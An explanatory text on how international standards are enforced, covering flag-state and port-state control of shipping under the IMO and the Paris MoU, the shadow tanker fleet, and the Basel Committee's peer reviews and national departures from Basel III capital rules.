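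The larger difference is that the United States now opposes the IMO measure. In the tanker cases, it either led the campaign or stayed outside the IMO rule without trying to stop it. Now it rejects any global carbon levy, proposes voluntary rewards that would also cover liquefied natural gas, and has threatened to use its ports against states that support the framework. A flag state whose ships call at both Rotterdam and Houston therefore faces opposing pressure from two large markets, and the American threats are harsher than an EU charge that owners can pay.

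Countries without important ports have to find other ways to apply pressure. Carbon Brief reports that Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, has spoken of taking the issue to other forums, such as the International Court of Justice.

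## How shipping rules are enforced by flag states and ports

The IMO employs no ship inspectors. A ship's flag state first checks that the hull is sound and the fire pumps work, usually by hiring a private firm. Officials in the ports where the ship calls can check again.

### One ship and its certificates

Suppose a company in Athens buys a secondhand bulk carrier and registers it in Panama. The registry asks for proof of ownership, proof that the ship has left its old register, and a fee. Panama must then ensure that the ship complies with SOLAS, MARPOL and the other treaties Panama has joined. Because the ship may be in Brazil or China when a survey is due, Panama, like most flag states, authorizes classification societies to survey ships and issue certificates on its behalf.

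The owner chooses and pays a classification society that Panama has approved. The society's surveyors inspect the ship every year and carry out a much fuller survey every five years, normally in dry dock. If they are satisfied, they issue certificates for the hull and machinery, safety equipment, radio and pollution controls, and often the ISM certificates too.

The ship then calls at Antwerp, where a Belgian inspector checks the certificates and walks around the ship. If a fire door will not close and the emergency generator will not start, the inspector has clear grounds to look more closely. Defects that make a ship clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment justify detention. A detained ship stays in port until the defects are repaired, unless the inspector lets it sail to a repair yard elsewhere. The owner pays for the repairs and earns nothing while the ship is idle.

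Belgium belongs to the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), an agreement among the maritime authorities of Canada and most European coastal states. Its members can ban a ship from all their ports if it leaves detention without permission or never arrives at the agreed repair yard. They can also ban a ship that inspectors keep detaining, usually after the third detention within two or three years if its flag has a poor record. The first such ban lasts at least three months. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 45 bans from 2023 to 2025, 33 of them for repeated detentions.

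### Registries that compete for ships

Panama runs an open registry, so the Athens company needs no tie to the country beyond registration. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) reports that the three largest open registries held about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity on 1 January 2026. Liberia had about 18%, Panama 14% and the Marshall Islands 13%. Much of the Greek-owned fleet sails under these flags.

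A registry earns fees from each ship and loses them if the owner moves the ship to another flag. Strict enforcement therefore costs the registry money, while the damage from lax enforcement usually falls on another country's coast or on a foreign crew. A small state with no ships of its own has little at stake beyond these fees.

Competition can also reward a good record, because port inspectors visit ships from well-performing flags less often. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) describes the largest registries as selling round-the-clock service, predictable prices and a place on the Paris MoU's White List of good performers. The International Chamber of Shipping scores flag states on 19 criteria. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reported that the five largest open registries each had at most one potential weakness. The Chamber represents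 shipowners, who choose these flags, but port inspection records broadly support its view. Most weak enforcers are small registries that take old ships.

Owners can also shop around among classification societies. When inspectors detain a ship, they judge whether its society should have caught the problem. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published* reports that inspectors linked 97 of 566 detentions (17%) to the societies in 2018. The large firms do well on this measure. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors held the Norwegian-based society DNV responsible for 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections of ships it had certified (0.14%). The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273 (4%). A flag state could drop a society with such a record, but shipowners on its register may have chosen that society because it is cheap or lenient.

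### The Paris Memorandum

The Amoco Cadiz spill of 1978 increased pressure on European governments to inspect foreign ships together, and fourteen of them signed the Paris Memorandum in 1982. If only one port inspected strictly, it might lose traffic to its neighbours, and owners could send substandard ships to the most lenient port. Under the Memorandum, ports use common procedures and share their results, so a ship that passes in Rotterdam need not repeat the same inspection in Hamburg a week later. Eight other regional agreements now work similarly, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system.

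Inspectors select ships by risk. A shared database gives each ship a risk profile based on its type and age, its own inspection history, and the records of its flag, classification society and operating company. High-risk ships are due for inspection every five or six months, standard-risk ships every ten to twelve months and low-risk ships every two to three years. An accident or a complaint from the crew can prompt an earlier inspection.

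To qualify as low-risk, a ship must fly a White List flag whose government has undergone an IMO audit. This disadvantages small registries, because a flag needs at least 30 inspections in three years to appear on the list. Swiss ships, for example, cannot qualify, although Switzerland has had its audit.

Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, found at least one fault in 60% of them and detained 688 ships. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from 4.03% in 2024 and 2.99% in 2019. The Paris MoU sees the rise as a possible sign of falling standards, but found no particular kind of fault that explained it. The rate was also close to 3.9% in 2016 and 2017, so the 2019 rate may have been unusually low. Fire safety accounted for the most faults, about 17% of the total. General cargo ships made up 41% of detentions, and their detention rate was 6.8%, compared with 2.0% for container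 ships.

### How the ranking works

The Paris MoU ranks flags on a White, Grey or Black List according to their detentions over three years. The difficulty is that a flag with few inspections can have a bad run by chance. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) deals with this by setting a limit for each flag:

black list limit = N·p + 0.5 + z·√(N·p·(1−p)).

N is the number of inspections and p is the detention rate the members are willing to tolerate, 7%. The last term allows for chance, with z = 1.645 for a confidence level of 95%, and the 0.5 adjusts for the fact that detentions come in whole numbers. For a flag with 100 inspections, the limit is

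7 + 0.5 + 1.645 × √6.51 = 11.7,

so 12 detentions put it on the Black List. Subtracting the last two terms instead of adding them gives the limit for the White List, here 2.3. A flag with two detentions is therefore white, and one with three to eleven is grey.

The current lists came into force on 1 July 2026 and run until 6 July 2027, according to Paris MoU (2026). They contain 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black, including these:

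| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Detention rate | Black list limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marshall Islands** | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 392 | White |
| **Liberia** | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 476 | White |
| **Panama** | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 433 | White |
| **Sierra Leone** | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | 18 | Grey |
| **Comoros** | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | 25 | Black |
| **Tanzania** | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | 21 | Black |
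| **Cameroon** | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 15 | Black |

Panama and Sierra Leone have almost the same detention rate but are on different lists. Panama had nearly 6,000 inspections, so its rate is very unlikely to be below the tolerated 7% by chance, while Sierra Leone's might be. To rank flags within each list, the Paris MoU changes the tolerated rate in steps of three percentage points and repeats the test. Cameroon would fail even if the tolerated rate were 25%.

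The Black List had 24 flags in 2009, inforMARE reported. Some registries have improved since, but the list is also a lenient test. Its 7% benchmark is well above the average detention rate, so a flag can be on the White List with a worse-than-average record. The Paris MoU will replace the formula in July 2027. According to the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, a classification society will then be a high performer only if its detention rate is better than the average, and a low performer if its rate is at least twice the average. The new method for flags is to be consistent with this. On the 2023–25 figures, when the average was about 4%, Liberia and Panama would drop to the middle group. Their owners would then face more inspections, which would give the registries a strong reason to remove their worst ships.

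A flag's record can also differ between regions. Sierra Leone's ships were detained in 163 of 1,197 inspections in the Asia-Pacific region, a rate of 13.6%, which puts the flag among the low performers in Tokyo MOU's *Flag Performance List* (2026). Owners may send their better ships to Europe, or inspectors in the two regions may apply different standards.

### Do inspections make ships safer?

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*, studied 4,080 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001. They estimated that a ship had 63% fewer deficiencies at its next inspection. Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because inspectors tend to pick ships in unusually bad condition, and such ships are likely to look more normal the next time. An owner may also repair only what the inspector listed.

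Accidents are a better test of whether inspections work. In *Estimated Incident Cost Savings in Shipping Due to Inspections* (2011), Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij used data on half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007 to estimate how much an inspection reduced a ship's risk of total loss, and converted the reduction into money. The average benefit of a port inspection was roughly $70,000 to $190,000, but the median was about $20,000 to $45,000. A few inspections of large or old ships therefore account for much of the benefit, which supports selecting ships by risk. Inspections by customers, such as oil companies, had even larger benefits.

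These estimates depend on how well the statistical model accounts for the differences between inspected and uninspected ships. Still, they are more informative than the evidence inspection bodies usually give. For instance, *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports that the Tokyo MoU treats the fall in its region's casualty rate, and its correlation with detentions, as proof that its inspections work. But casualty and detention rates could both have fallen because owners scrapped old ships.

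### Auditing the flag states

Port inspectors check a flag state's ships but not the office that is supposed to supervise them. The IMO began auditing those offices voluntarily in 2006 and made the audits mandatory in 2016 by amending SOLAS and several other treaties, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*. The first mandatory round has covered 168 member states, and the second starts in July 2027.

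The auditors are specialists whom governments nominate, but they work for the IMO. Under the revised rules in IMO (2025), they examine whether a state has put the treaties into national law, how it investigates accidents and what it does about violations. They check how it authorizes and monitors classification societies, which matters most for a registry that has delegated nearly all its surveys. The audit also covers the state's duties as a port and coastal state.

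Other governments receive the final report, but the public sees it only if the audited state agreed to publication before the audit. The IMO also publishes summaries of common problems without naming the states. Under the new rules, it should publish a chart for each state showing how fully the state has implemented the requirements. This is an improvement because shipowners, insurers and journalists currently cannot learn the result for a state that keeps its report private.

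A state with a bad audit result must draw up a plan to correct the problems and complete it within three years. It may receive training or expert help. The rules contain no fine, and the state keeps its vote and its right to register ships. Even the Paris MoU's low-risk criteria require only that the flag state has undergone an audit, whatever the result.

In the second round of audits, which may last up to nine years, the IMO will group states by the date of their last audit. Within each group, auditors will go first to the states with the most unfinished corrections. States that average at least 70% on three indicators can have a shorter audit. Suppose a state reports that it meets 90% of its treaty obligations, answers 85% of a questionnaire satisfactorily and has corrected 40% of the earlier problems. Its average is 72%, so it qualifies even though most of those problems remain. Auditors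 would still have to examine the areas where they remain, but the state's own reporting strongly influences how closely auditors examine everything else.

### The shadow fleet

Since 2022 a growing number of tankers have operated largely outside this system. In December of that year the G7 countries and the EU barred their insurers and shipping companies from handling Russian crude sold above a capped price. Traders bought old tankers, often through companies that hide the real owner, and insured them elsewhere or not at all. Similar ships already carried Iranian and Venezuelan oil. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) estimates that there are about 1,000 of these tankers, or 15–20% of the world's tanker fleet, though counts vary greatly with the definition.

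Port state control depends on ships calling at ports that inspect them. Paris MoU members suspended Russia in May 2022, so a shadow tanker can load in a Russian Baltic port, pass Denmark and unload in India without entering a port where the MoU applies. The Paris MoU warns that such ships may be substandard and that its regular inspections do not reach them. Coastal states cannot simply stop them either, because foreign ships have a right of innocent passage.

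Western governments therefore pressured the registries. Barbados and Palau removed all the sanctioned shadow ships from their registers, and Panama cut their number by almost two-thirds, according to *Russian flag refuge* (2026), a briefing by the think tank Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA). Many ships moved to the flags of Comoros and Gambia. After the EU and Britain sanctioned the company that ran the Comoros registry, registrations of shadow ships under both flags collapsed.

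Many of the ships then used false flags, claiming registration in countries that had never granted it. Some of the supporting documents come from fake registries with convincing websites. A false flag makes a ship stateless, and under the law of the sea a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel is stateless. In the first half of 2026, authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers off European coasts (FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026)). CREA found that the number of Russia-linked shadow ships under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June 2026.

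Many of the ships have moved to the Russian flag. Russia's register grew from 280 ships to 382 between January 2025 and June 2026, and 87% of the ships that joined were already under sanctions. This is progress legally, because each of these ships now has a government responsible for it, but Russia may do little in practice. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier Arctic Metagaz had an explosion in the Mediterranean and drifted for over a month. Russia sent no salvage team, and CREA reports that Libya, Malta and Italy had to manage the danger.

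The use of false flags is still growing worldwide. The IMO's database listed 587 ships under false flags in late November 2026, up from 529 in April, and nearly 40 member states had reported misuse of their flags (Schuler, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, 2026). The analytics company Kpler counted 354 ships at risk of using false flags in October, up from 157 eleven months earlier (FleetLeaks, *Maritime Risk Soars*, 2026). The same report describes widespread use of fake identities by ships linked to Iran, so the total can rise despite the decline in the Russian trade.

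In April 2026 the IMO adopted guidelines for registries on checking owners more carefully and keeping better records. The guidelines may help honest registries that lack staff, but they cannot stop someone from inventing a registry.

The Caroline Bezengi, a 25-year-old tanker carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman, and oil reached the mainland. According to FleetLeaks, the registered owner had already dissolved and the flag state had suspended its registry because of fraud. No insurer had come forward to pay for the cleanup, which could cost $200–500 million.

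## Basel's peer reviews and how they press members to comply

Because its standards have no legal force, the Basel Committee relies on the commitments in its charter. Members agree to put the standards into national law on time and to let other members review their rules. A member that cannot copy a standard literally should find the closest equivalent. The charter contains no penalty for breaking these commitments.

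The officials who make these commitments cannot always keep them. American regulators sit on the Committee and write the US capital rules, but within limits that Congress sets. In the EU, the European Parliament and national governments pass the main rules as legislation, and supervisors only advise them.

### How a review works

The Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) began in 2012. One part of it tracks whether members adopt standards on time. Members report whether they have drafted, published or brought into force each standard, and the Committee publishes their answers with a green, yellow or red code. This puts mild pressure on members. The net stable funding ratio, which makes banks finance long-term lending with money that is unlikely to be withdrawn quickly, was due in January 2018. More than two years later, it was in force in only 12 of 27 jurisdictions, according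 to the Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020).

The other part is a peer review of what the national rules contain. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a process of about a year:

1. The country's regulators complete a self-assessment of their rules against the standard.
2. A senior official from another member leads a team of outside experts, typically six for the latest capital rules. One expert compares the national text with the standard line by line and flags anything that is not clearly compliant. A colleague then removes differences that would not matter in practice.
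3. The team collects data from banks that normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. It estimates how much each deviation changes their reported ratios, and whether the effect could become important within three years.
4. The regulators can still amend their rules until a cut-off date, usually about three months before publication. Later changes do not affect the published grade.
5. The team proposes a grade for each component of the standard and one overall, and a separate group checks the draft.
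6. The Committee approves the report by consensus, with the country under review taking no part in the decision, and publishes it together with that country's response.

The top grade, "compliant", means that any deviations from the Basel standards have no impact on financial stability or on fair competition between international banks. "Largely compliant" means a limited impact, "materially non-compliant" a significant one and "non-compliant" a severe one. In 2025 the Committee replaced "materially non-compliant" with the milder-sounding "partially non-compliant".

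Strict rules in one area cannot make up for weak ones in another. Reviewers record a country's reasons for deviating but do not consider them when grading. As a guide, the overall grade should be at most one level above the lowest component grade.

### Grades and corrections

By late 2020 the reviews of the earlier Basel III standards had produced these overall grades, counting the EU as one jurisdiction:

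| Standard | Compliant | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-based capital** | 15 | 3 (Indonesia, South Korea, United States) | 1 (EU) |
| **Liquidity coverage ratio** (enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress) | 16 | 3 (EU, India, Saudi Arabia) | 0 |
| **Extra rules for the largest global banks** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net stable funding ratio** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Large exposures** (limits on lending to one borrower) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

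The Committee has since reviewed all the other members except Russia on the last two standards, and not all received the top grade. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reported that Britain received the second-highest grade on both.

The grades are better than members' original rules would have earned. In the capital reviews, reviewers found more than 1,200 deviations, an average of over 60 per rulebook, and members corrected most of them before the reviews ended. In the liquidity reviews, reviewers found more than 200, and members corrected the vast majority.

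In China's case, the capital review began in January 2013. In July the Chinese regulator issued further notices that changed, among other things, how banks treat exposures to clearing houses and what they disclose about their capital, according to beSpacific's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013). The Committee published the report in September with the grade "compliant".

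### The European and American grades of 2014

The Committee published its capital reviews of the EU and the United States on the same day in December 2014. Its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) graded eight of 14 components compliant and four largely compliant. It gave a grade of materially non-compliant to the rules on banks' internal credit models and non-compliant to those on counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a derivative will not pay. The EU's overall grade was "materially non-compliant", the worst that any member received.

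One reason was a discount for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. Basel III raised the total capital requirement, including a new buffer, from 8% to 10.5% of risk-weighted assets. EU law multiplied the risk-weighted amount of these loans by 0.7619. For loans with a risk-weighted value of €100 million, the requirement was therefore

0.7619 × 100 × 10.5% = €8 million,

exactly what it had been before Basel III. EU law also let banks with internal models keep some exposures permanently on the simpler standardized approach, which often gave government debt a weight of zero.

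The EU received its lowest component grade for its rules on derivatives. A derivative loses value when the other party looks less likely to pay, even if that party never defaults. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against such losses, but the EU exempted many contracts with governments and non-financial companies.

The European Commission welcomed the reviews but disputed parts of the result in its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014). It pointed out that the EU applies its rules to all its roughly 8,000 banks, not just the international ones that Basel standards are meant for. The 20 banks in the review also held far more capital than the minimum, even after correcting for the deviations. Lawmakers had introduced the small-business discount to protect lending and jobs.

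Senior members of the European Parliament were angrier. Agence Europe's *Irritation at European Parliament over Basel Committee criticisms* (2014) quotes their joint statement, which called the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency". They said, correctly, that its opinion could not change decisions taken democratically, but the leaders of the EU's largest members had endorsed Basel III at G20 summits.

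The Commission's point about 8,000 banks is weaker than it sounds. *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, notes that the EU could have limited the contested provisions to small and mid-sized banks. The Committee would then have had nothing to object to.

The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* graded the country "largely compliant" overall. Of the 13 components reviewed, seven were compliant, four were largely compliant, and two, securitization and the standardized approach to market risk, were materially non-compliant. Bruegel traces both non-compliant grades to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which barred regulators from relying on credit rating agencies. Congress had some reason for the ban, since the agencies had given top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the crisis.

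The team that reviewed the United States had a Swiss leader and seven other experts, five of them from the European Commission or EU countries. The American grade does not look harsh, though these five might have been tempted to retaliate for the EU's own grade. The United States and the EU each received an overall grade one level above that of their worst component, the highest that the current guidance would normally allow.

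The Commission had complained about inconsistent grading before. In 2012 a preliminary review of the EU's draft law found two components, internal credit models and the definition of capital, materially non-compliant. In *Commissioner Michel Barnier's Reaction To The Basel Committee's Preliminary "Regulatory Consistency Assessment"* (2012), the European Commission objected that the finding on models rested on banks leaving an average of 5.49% of their exposures outside the models. Another jurisdiction, evidently the United States, had received a better grade for the same component while its banks still used Basel I. By 2014 the reviewers had raised the EU's grade for the definition of capital by one level. Bruegel thinks EU negotiators had persuaded them the deviations mattered less than they first believed.

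### What makes members comply

The corrections are the best evidence that supervisors care about their standing with one another. Supervisors made most of them before the cut-off date, when changes could still improve the grade. But many of the corrections were probably easy to make. In the EU and the United States, the deviations that held down the grades came largely from elected legislatures, and supervisors could not remove them by issuing a notice.

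Bruegel also quotes a senior policymaker as saying that "compliance is influence", meaning that a member with a reputation for applying the agreed rules faithfully has more say over the next ones. The EU, for example, had criticized American delays over Basel II, but lost much of its authority to do so after 2014.

There is less evidence of pressure from investors and rating agencies. The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) reported Fitch's view that fixing the EU's deviations would be hard but would help restore investors' confidence in risk-weighted assets. Bruegel argued that investors could not tell how much lower European capital ratios would be under the full Basel rules. Neither measured whether the grade raised European banks' borrowing costs. If it did, the increase was not enough to bring EU law into line with Basel, and in 2019 the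 EU extended the small-business discount to larger loans.

The IMF and the World Bank examine countries' financial sectors in a separate programme. Their assessors use the Committee's core principles for supervision, under which capital rules for international banks should be no weaker than the Basel standards. These assessments matter most to governments that need the two institutions' money or approval. In case studies of developing countries, Jones found the clearest effect in the West African monetary union, whose regional authorities adopted Basel II and III with strong encouragement from the IMF.

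Host countries can apply pressure through market access, as the United States and Britain did before the 1988 accord. A foreign bank that wants the wider powers of a financial holding company in the United States can rely on its home capital ratios if its supervisor has adopted the Basel standards. Otherwise it has to convince the Federal Reserve that its capital is comparable. The EU keeps a list of countries whose bank rules it considers equivalent to its own. European banks can treat loans to banks in those countries as interbank loans. Loans to banks elsewhere count as company loans and often need more capital. The European Commission (2014) adopted the first list a week after the EU received a bad grade in its Basel review.

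### Why countries outside the Committee adopt the rules

The Committee does not review non-member countries, but its standards are widely in force there too, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes. This is partly because a bank that wants to open branches abroad benefits if foreign supervisors recognize its home rules.

Jones's cases show that local ambitions also matter. Rwanda's government wanted to turn the country into a financial centre and adopted advanced Basel rules to signal it was serious, although its banks were small and simple. Ethiopia's government directed much of the country's credit itself, had little interest in foreign banks and did not adopt Basel II or III. Outside pressure therefore seems to work mainly on governments that want something from foreign investors, supervisors or lenders.

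Governments can also adopt a standard as a substitute for applying it. In *Governing Finance* (2008), Walter describes "mock compliance" in East Asia after the financial crisis of 1997–98. Governments adopted international standards under pressure from the IMF and investors, but officials often did not enforce them when enforcement would hurt influential companies and outsiders would struggle to notice the lapse.

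### Compliant on paper

The Committee's reviews would not catch mock compliance. The reviewers compare texts, and the handbook excludes checks on whether banks follow a compliant rule or how well supervisors enforce it. The Committee graded Russia's capital rules "compliant" in March 2016. In August 2017, Russia's central bank had to rescue Otkritie, one of the country's largest private banks. The IMF and World Bank assessments cover supervision in practice but do not compare the capital rules line by line.

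Some members have made the opposite complaint, that the reviews are too attached to wording. They asked for more judgment and less mechanical grading, according to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*. *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP* (Carney 2025), written for the American Bankers Association, called for reviews that recognize outcomes instead of checking boxes. The handbook now contains repeated instructions to put substance before form. Going much further in that direction would be risky, because a country could earn a good grade for high capital levels that its supervisors are free to lower the following year. Banks would also gain from softer grading of the rules they dislike.

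The reviews are also slow. The Basel Committee plans to publish its reviews of the final Basel III rules on risk-weighted assets between late 2026 and mid-2030. The reviews of the EU and the United States are due in the second quarter of 2029, more than eleven years after the Committee agreed on most of those rules. A member that has not published all its final rules by 1 January 2028 will receive a default grade of "non-compliant" until it publishes them.

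### Different risk weights for the same loans

Banks in two countries that use internal models can report different capital ratios for the same assets, even if the countries have identical rules and enforce them equally well. The Committee tested how large these differences were.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used supervisory data from more than 100 large banks. It found that up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk weights reflected real differences in what they held, which is how the system should work. To study the rest, the Committee asked 32 international banks to assess the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. Such large borrowers rarely default, so the banks had little data for estimating losses.

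The Committee then calculated how far these differences could move a bank's capital ratio. Under the most extreme models, a ratio of 10% would become anything from about 8% to 12%. Most of the 32 banks were within one percentage point of the benchmark, but for a bank at either extreme, the choice of model moved the ratio by about as much as Basel III raised the capital requirement, which went from 8% to 10.5%.

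The spread was wider for trading assets. For the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, 15 banks calculated the capital they would need for identical hypothetical portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the results ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Supervisors caused some of this variation by requiring some banks to apply higher multipliers to their model results. In a second round, the Committee found that variation usually grew with the complexity of the positions. It cautioned that hypothetical portfolios show the potential for variation rather than the actual variation in banks' real holdings.

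These findings contributed to the final Basel III reforms, including the output floor. The Committee will not repeat the comparison until members have fully implemented the new rules on risk-weighted assets.

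## How countries departed from the final Basel III reforms

The final part of Basel III, agreed in December 2017, changed how banks calculate risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee's comparisons had shown that banks' own models could produce widely different results for the same loans. The Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) adds that banks have an incentive to keep risk weights low when those models set their capital requirements.

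The reforms ended the use of banks' own models for shareholdings and operational risk. For operational risk, one standard formula replaced four methods. For loans to other banks and to companies with revenue above €500 million, a bank may still estimate how likely the borrower is to default, but no longer how much the bank would lose. New rules for the trading book, meaning securities and derivatives that a bank holds to trade, had the same starting date as the other reforms, which was January 2023 after the Covid postponement.

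### How the floor works

The output floor requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the amount calculated under the standardized approaches. Negotiators settled this percentage last, according to the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform*. An earlier floor, based on Basel I, had failed partly because countries interpreted it differently.

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 billion under the standardized approaches and 60 billion under its own models. The floor is 72.5 billion, so the bank must use that figure. If it must hold capital equal to 7% of risk-weighted assets, its requirement rises about 21%, from 4.2 billion to 5.075 billion.

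The Committee phased the floor in from 50%, which would have spared this bank for several years:

| Floor | Risk-weighted assets that count (billion) | Capital at 7% (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 60 | 4.2 |
| **60%** | 60 | 4.2 |
| **65%** | 65 | 4.55 |
| **67.5%** | 67.5 | 4.725 |
| **70%** | 70 | 4.9 |
| **72.5%** | 72.5 | 5.075 |

Most of the output floor's effect comes in the last few steps of its phase-in, so a country can introduce the floor on time and still avoid most of that effect by stopping early.

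The reforms were also more demanding for some countries' banks than for others. European banks used internal models heavily and held many mortgages and company loans with low modelled risk weights. In 2017 the European Banking Authority estimated that the full package would raise EU banks' minimum Tier 1 capital (common equity plus a few similar instruments) by 12.9% on average.

### The American proposal that went beyond Basel

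In December 2017 the US banking agencies announced support for the reforms and said they would consider how to apply them at home, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2017). They did not publish a proposal until July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and it was stricter than the Basel text. It set risk weights for home loans 20 percentage points above Basel's. It also ended the use of internal models for credit risk and covered every bank with more than $100 billion in assets, including regional banks with little foreign business. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports an estimated 16% increase in CET1 requirements for the affected bank holding companies.

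Bank associations ran television advertisements against the US plan, some of them during football games, warning that it would make mortgages and small-business loans more expensive. They also threatened to sue, and in December 2023 the chief executives of eight large banks criticized the plan before a Senate committee. Housing and civil rights groups also objected to its risk weights for mortgages.

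Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, promised broad changes to the US proposal in March 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Barr says ‘broad’ changes coming to Basel III capital proposal* (2024). That September he outlined a version that would have raised capital requirements for the largest global banks by 9%, but the agencies never issued it.

The retreat of 2024 is the best evidence that the banks' campaign worked, because Barr was in charge before and after it. The 2024 election contributed at least as much as the banks did to what followed. Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal, took over Barr's supervisory post in 2025 and led the work on replacing the proposal.

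### The proposal of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 the agencies published three new proposals. One would apply the final Basel III rules to the largest banks, and another would lower risk weights for most other banks. The third would recalculate the surcharge, the extra capital that the largest global banks must hold because their failure would do the most damage. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek comments, and that Barr, still a governor, cast the vote against.

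The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) contains the staff's estimates of the change in CET1 requirements. The second column also includes the effect of changes to the annual stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates each large bank's losses in a hypothetical recession and sets an extra capital buffer based on those losses.

| Banks | Proposals alone | With stress-test changes |
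|---|---|---|
| **Largest and most international** | −2.4% | −4.8% |
| **Other large banks** | −3% | −5.2% |
| **Smaller banks** | −7.8% | Not applicable |

Staff expected Tier 1 requirements across the banking system to fall by about $117 billion, or a little under 6% of banks' capital, including the effect of an earlier cut to the leverage ratio. They said this would raise the probability of bank failures by an "immaterial amount" and leave requirements at least as strict as before the pandemic.

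The reduction in capital requirements comes from the new surcharge, not the Basel part of the package. In his dissent, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) estimated that the new surcharge would lower the largest banks' requirements by 3.8%. If the three proposals together lower them by 2.4%, the rest of the package must raise them by about 1.4%. The United States would be applying a mild version of Basel III while cutting a surcharge that it had previously set above the international minimum.

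Barr complained that this version is too mild. He counted more than 20 material departures that make it weaker than Basel. For example, Basel gives a lower capital charge to securitizations (bundles of loans sold as securities) only if they are simple and transparent enough, while the proposal would give it to all of them. The proposal would also drop the output floor. For trading risk, it would cap the capital requirement at the standardized result, so a bank whose model gave a higher figure could use the standardized one instead.

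Losing the floor would make little difference to most American banks. Like the 2023 proposal, this one ends internal models for credit risk, which leaves trading as the main area where a model could reduce required capital. Suppose a bank has standardized risk-weighted assets of 80 billion for loans and operations and 20 billion for trading. The Basel floor would be 72.5 billion. Even if the bank's trading model produced a figure of zero, the total would be 80 billion, and the floor would have no effect. It would matter only for a bank with an unusually large trading business and models that produce very low figures.

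Barr also warned that other countries would follow the American example on the floor in a "race to the bottom". This argument is harder to answer than his other one, because many of those countries still let banks use internal models for loans, and the floor matters a great deal for those banks.

Barr and the staff also disagreed about trading. Barr cited a 5.8% cut from the changes to market risk, once the stress test is included. Staff confirmed a figure of about 6%, but said counting the charges for derivatives and for operational risk from trading income turned it into a moderate increase. Both calculations can be right, but Barr's fits his concern better. He was asking whether banks would have enough capital against falling prices, and a charge for operational failures is meant for other losses.

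Bowman defended the proposal by saying that countries always adjust Basel standards to their own laws. For instance, because the Dodd-Frank Act bans the use of credit ratings in regulation, the proposal lets banks judge which companies are investment grade. Basel offers a similar method to countries that bar the use of ratings, but limits the lower risk weight to companies with listed securities. The proposal removes that condition. Bowman called ending the use of internal credit models the largest departure from Basel and said it makes American requirements higher than those abroad. Staff said the proposal as a whole was still stricter than the Basel standards.

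She also said that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part in it. The Committee can do little about such a threat from its most important member.

No final rule existed in early December 2026. The board had completed the stress-test changes on 30 September, again by 6–1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote on the capital rules before the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*), and the board scheduled it for 10 December (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). The largest banks would have a five-year transition if the final rule keeps the one in the proposal.

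### Europe's exceptions

The EU has applied most of the package since January 2025, including an output floor that started at 50% and reaches 72.5% in 2030. It has kept the capital discount for loans to small businesses and the exemptions for derivatives, both of which led the Basel Committee to give it poor grades in 2014. It also added a temporary exception to the output floor.

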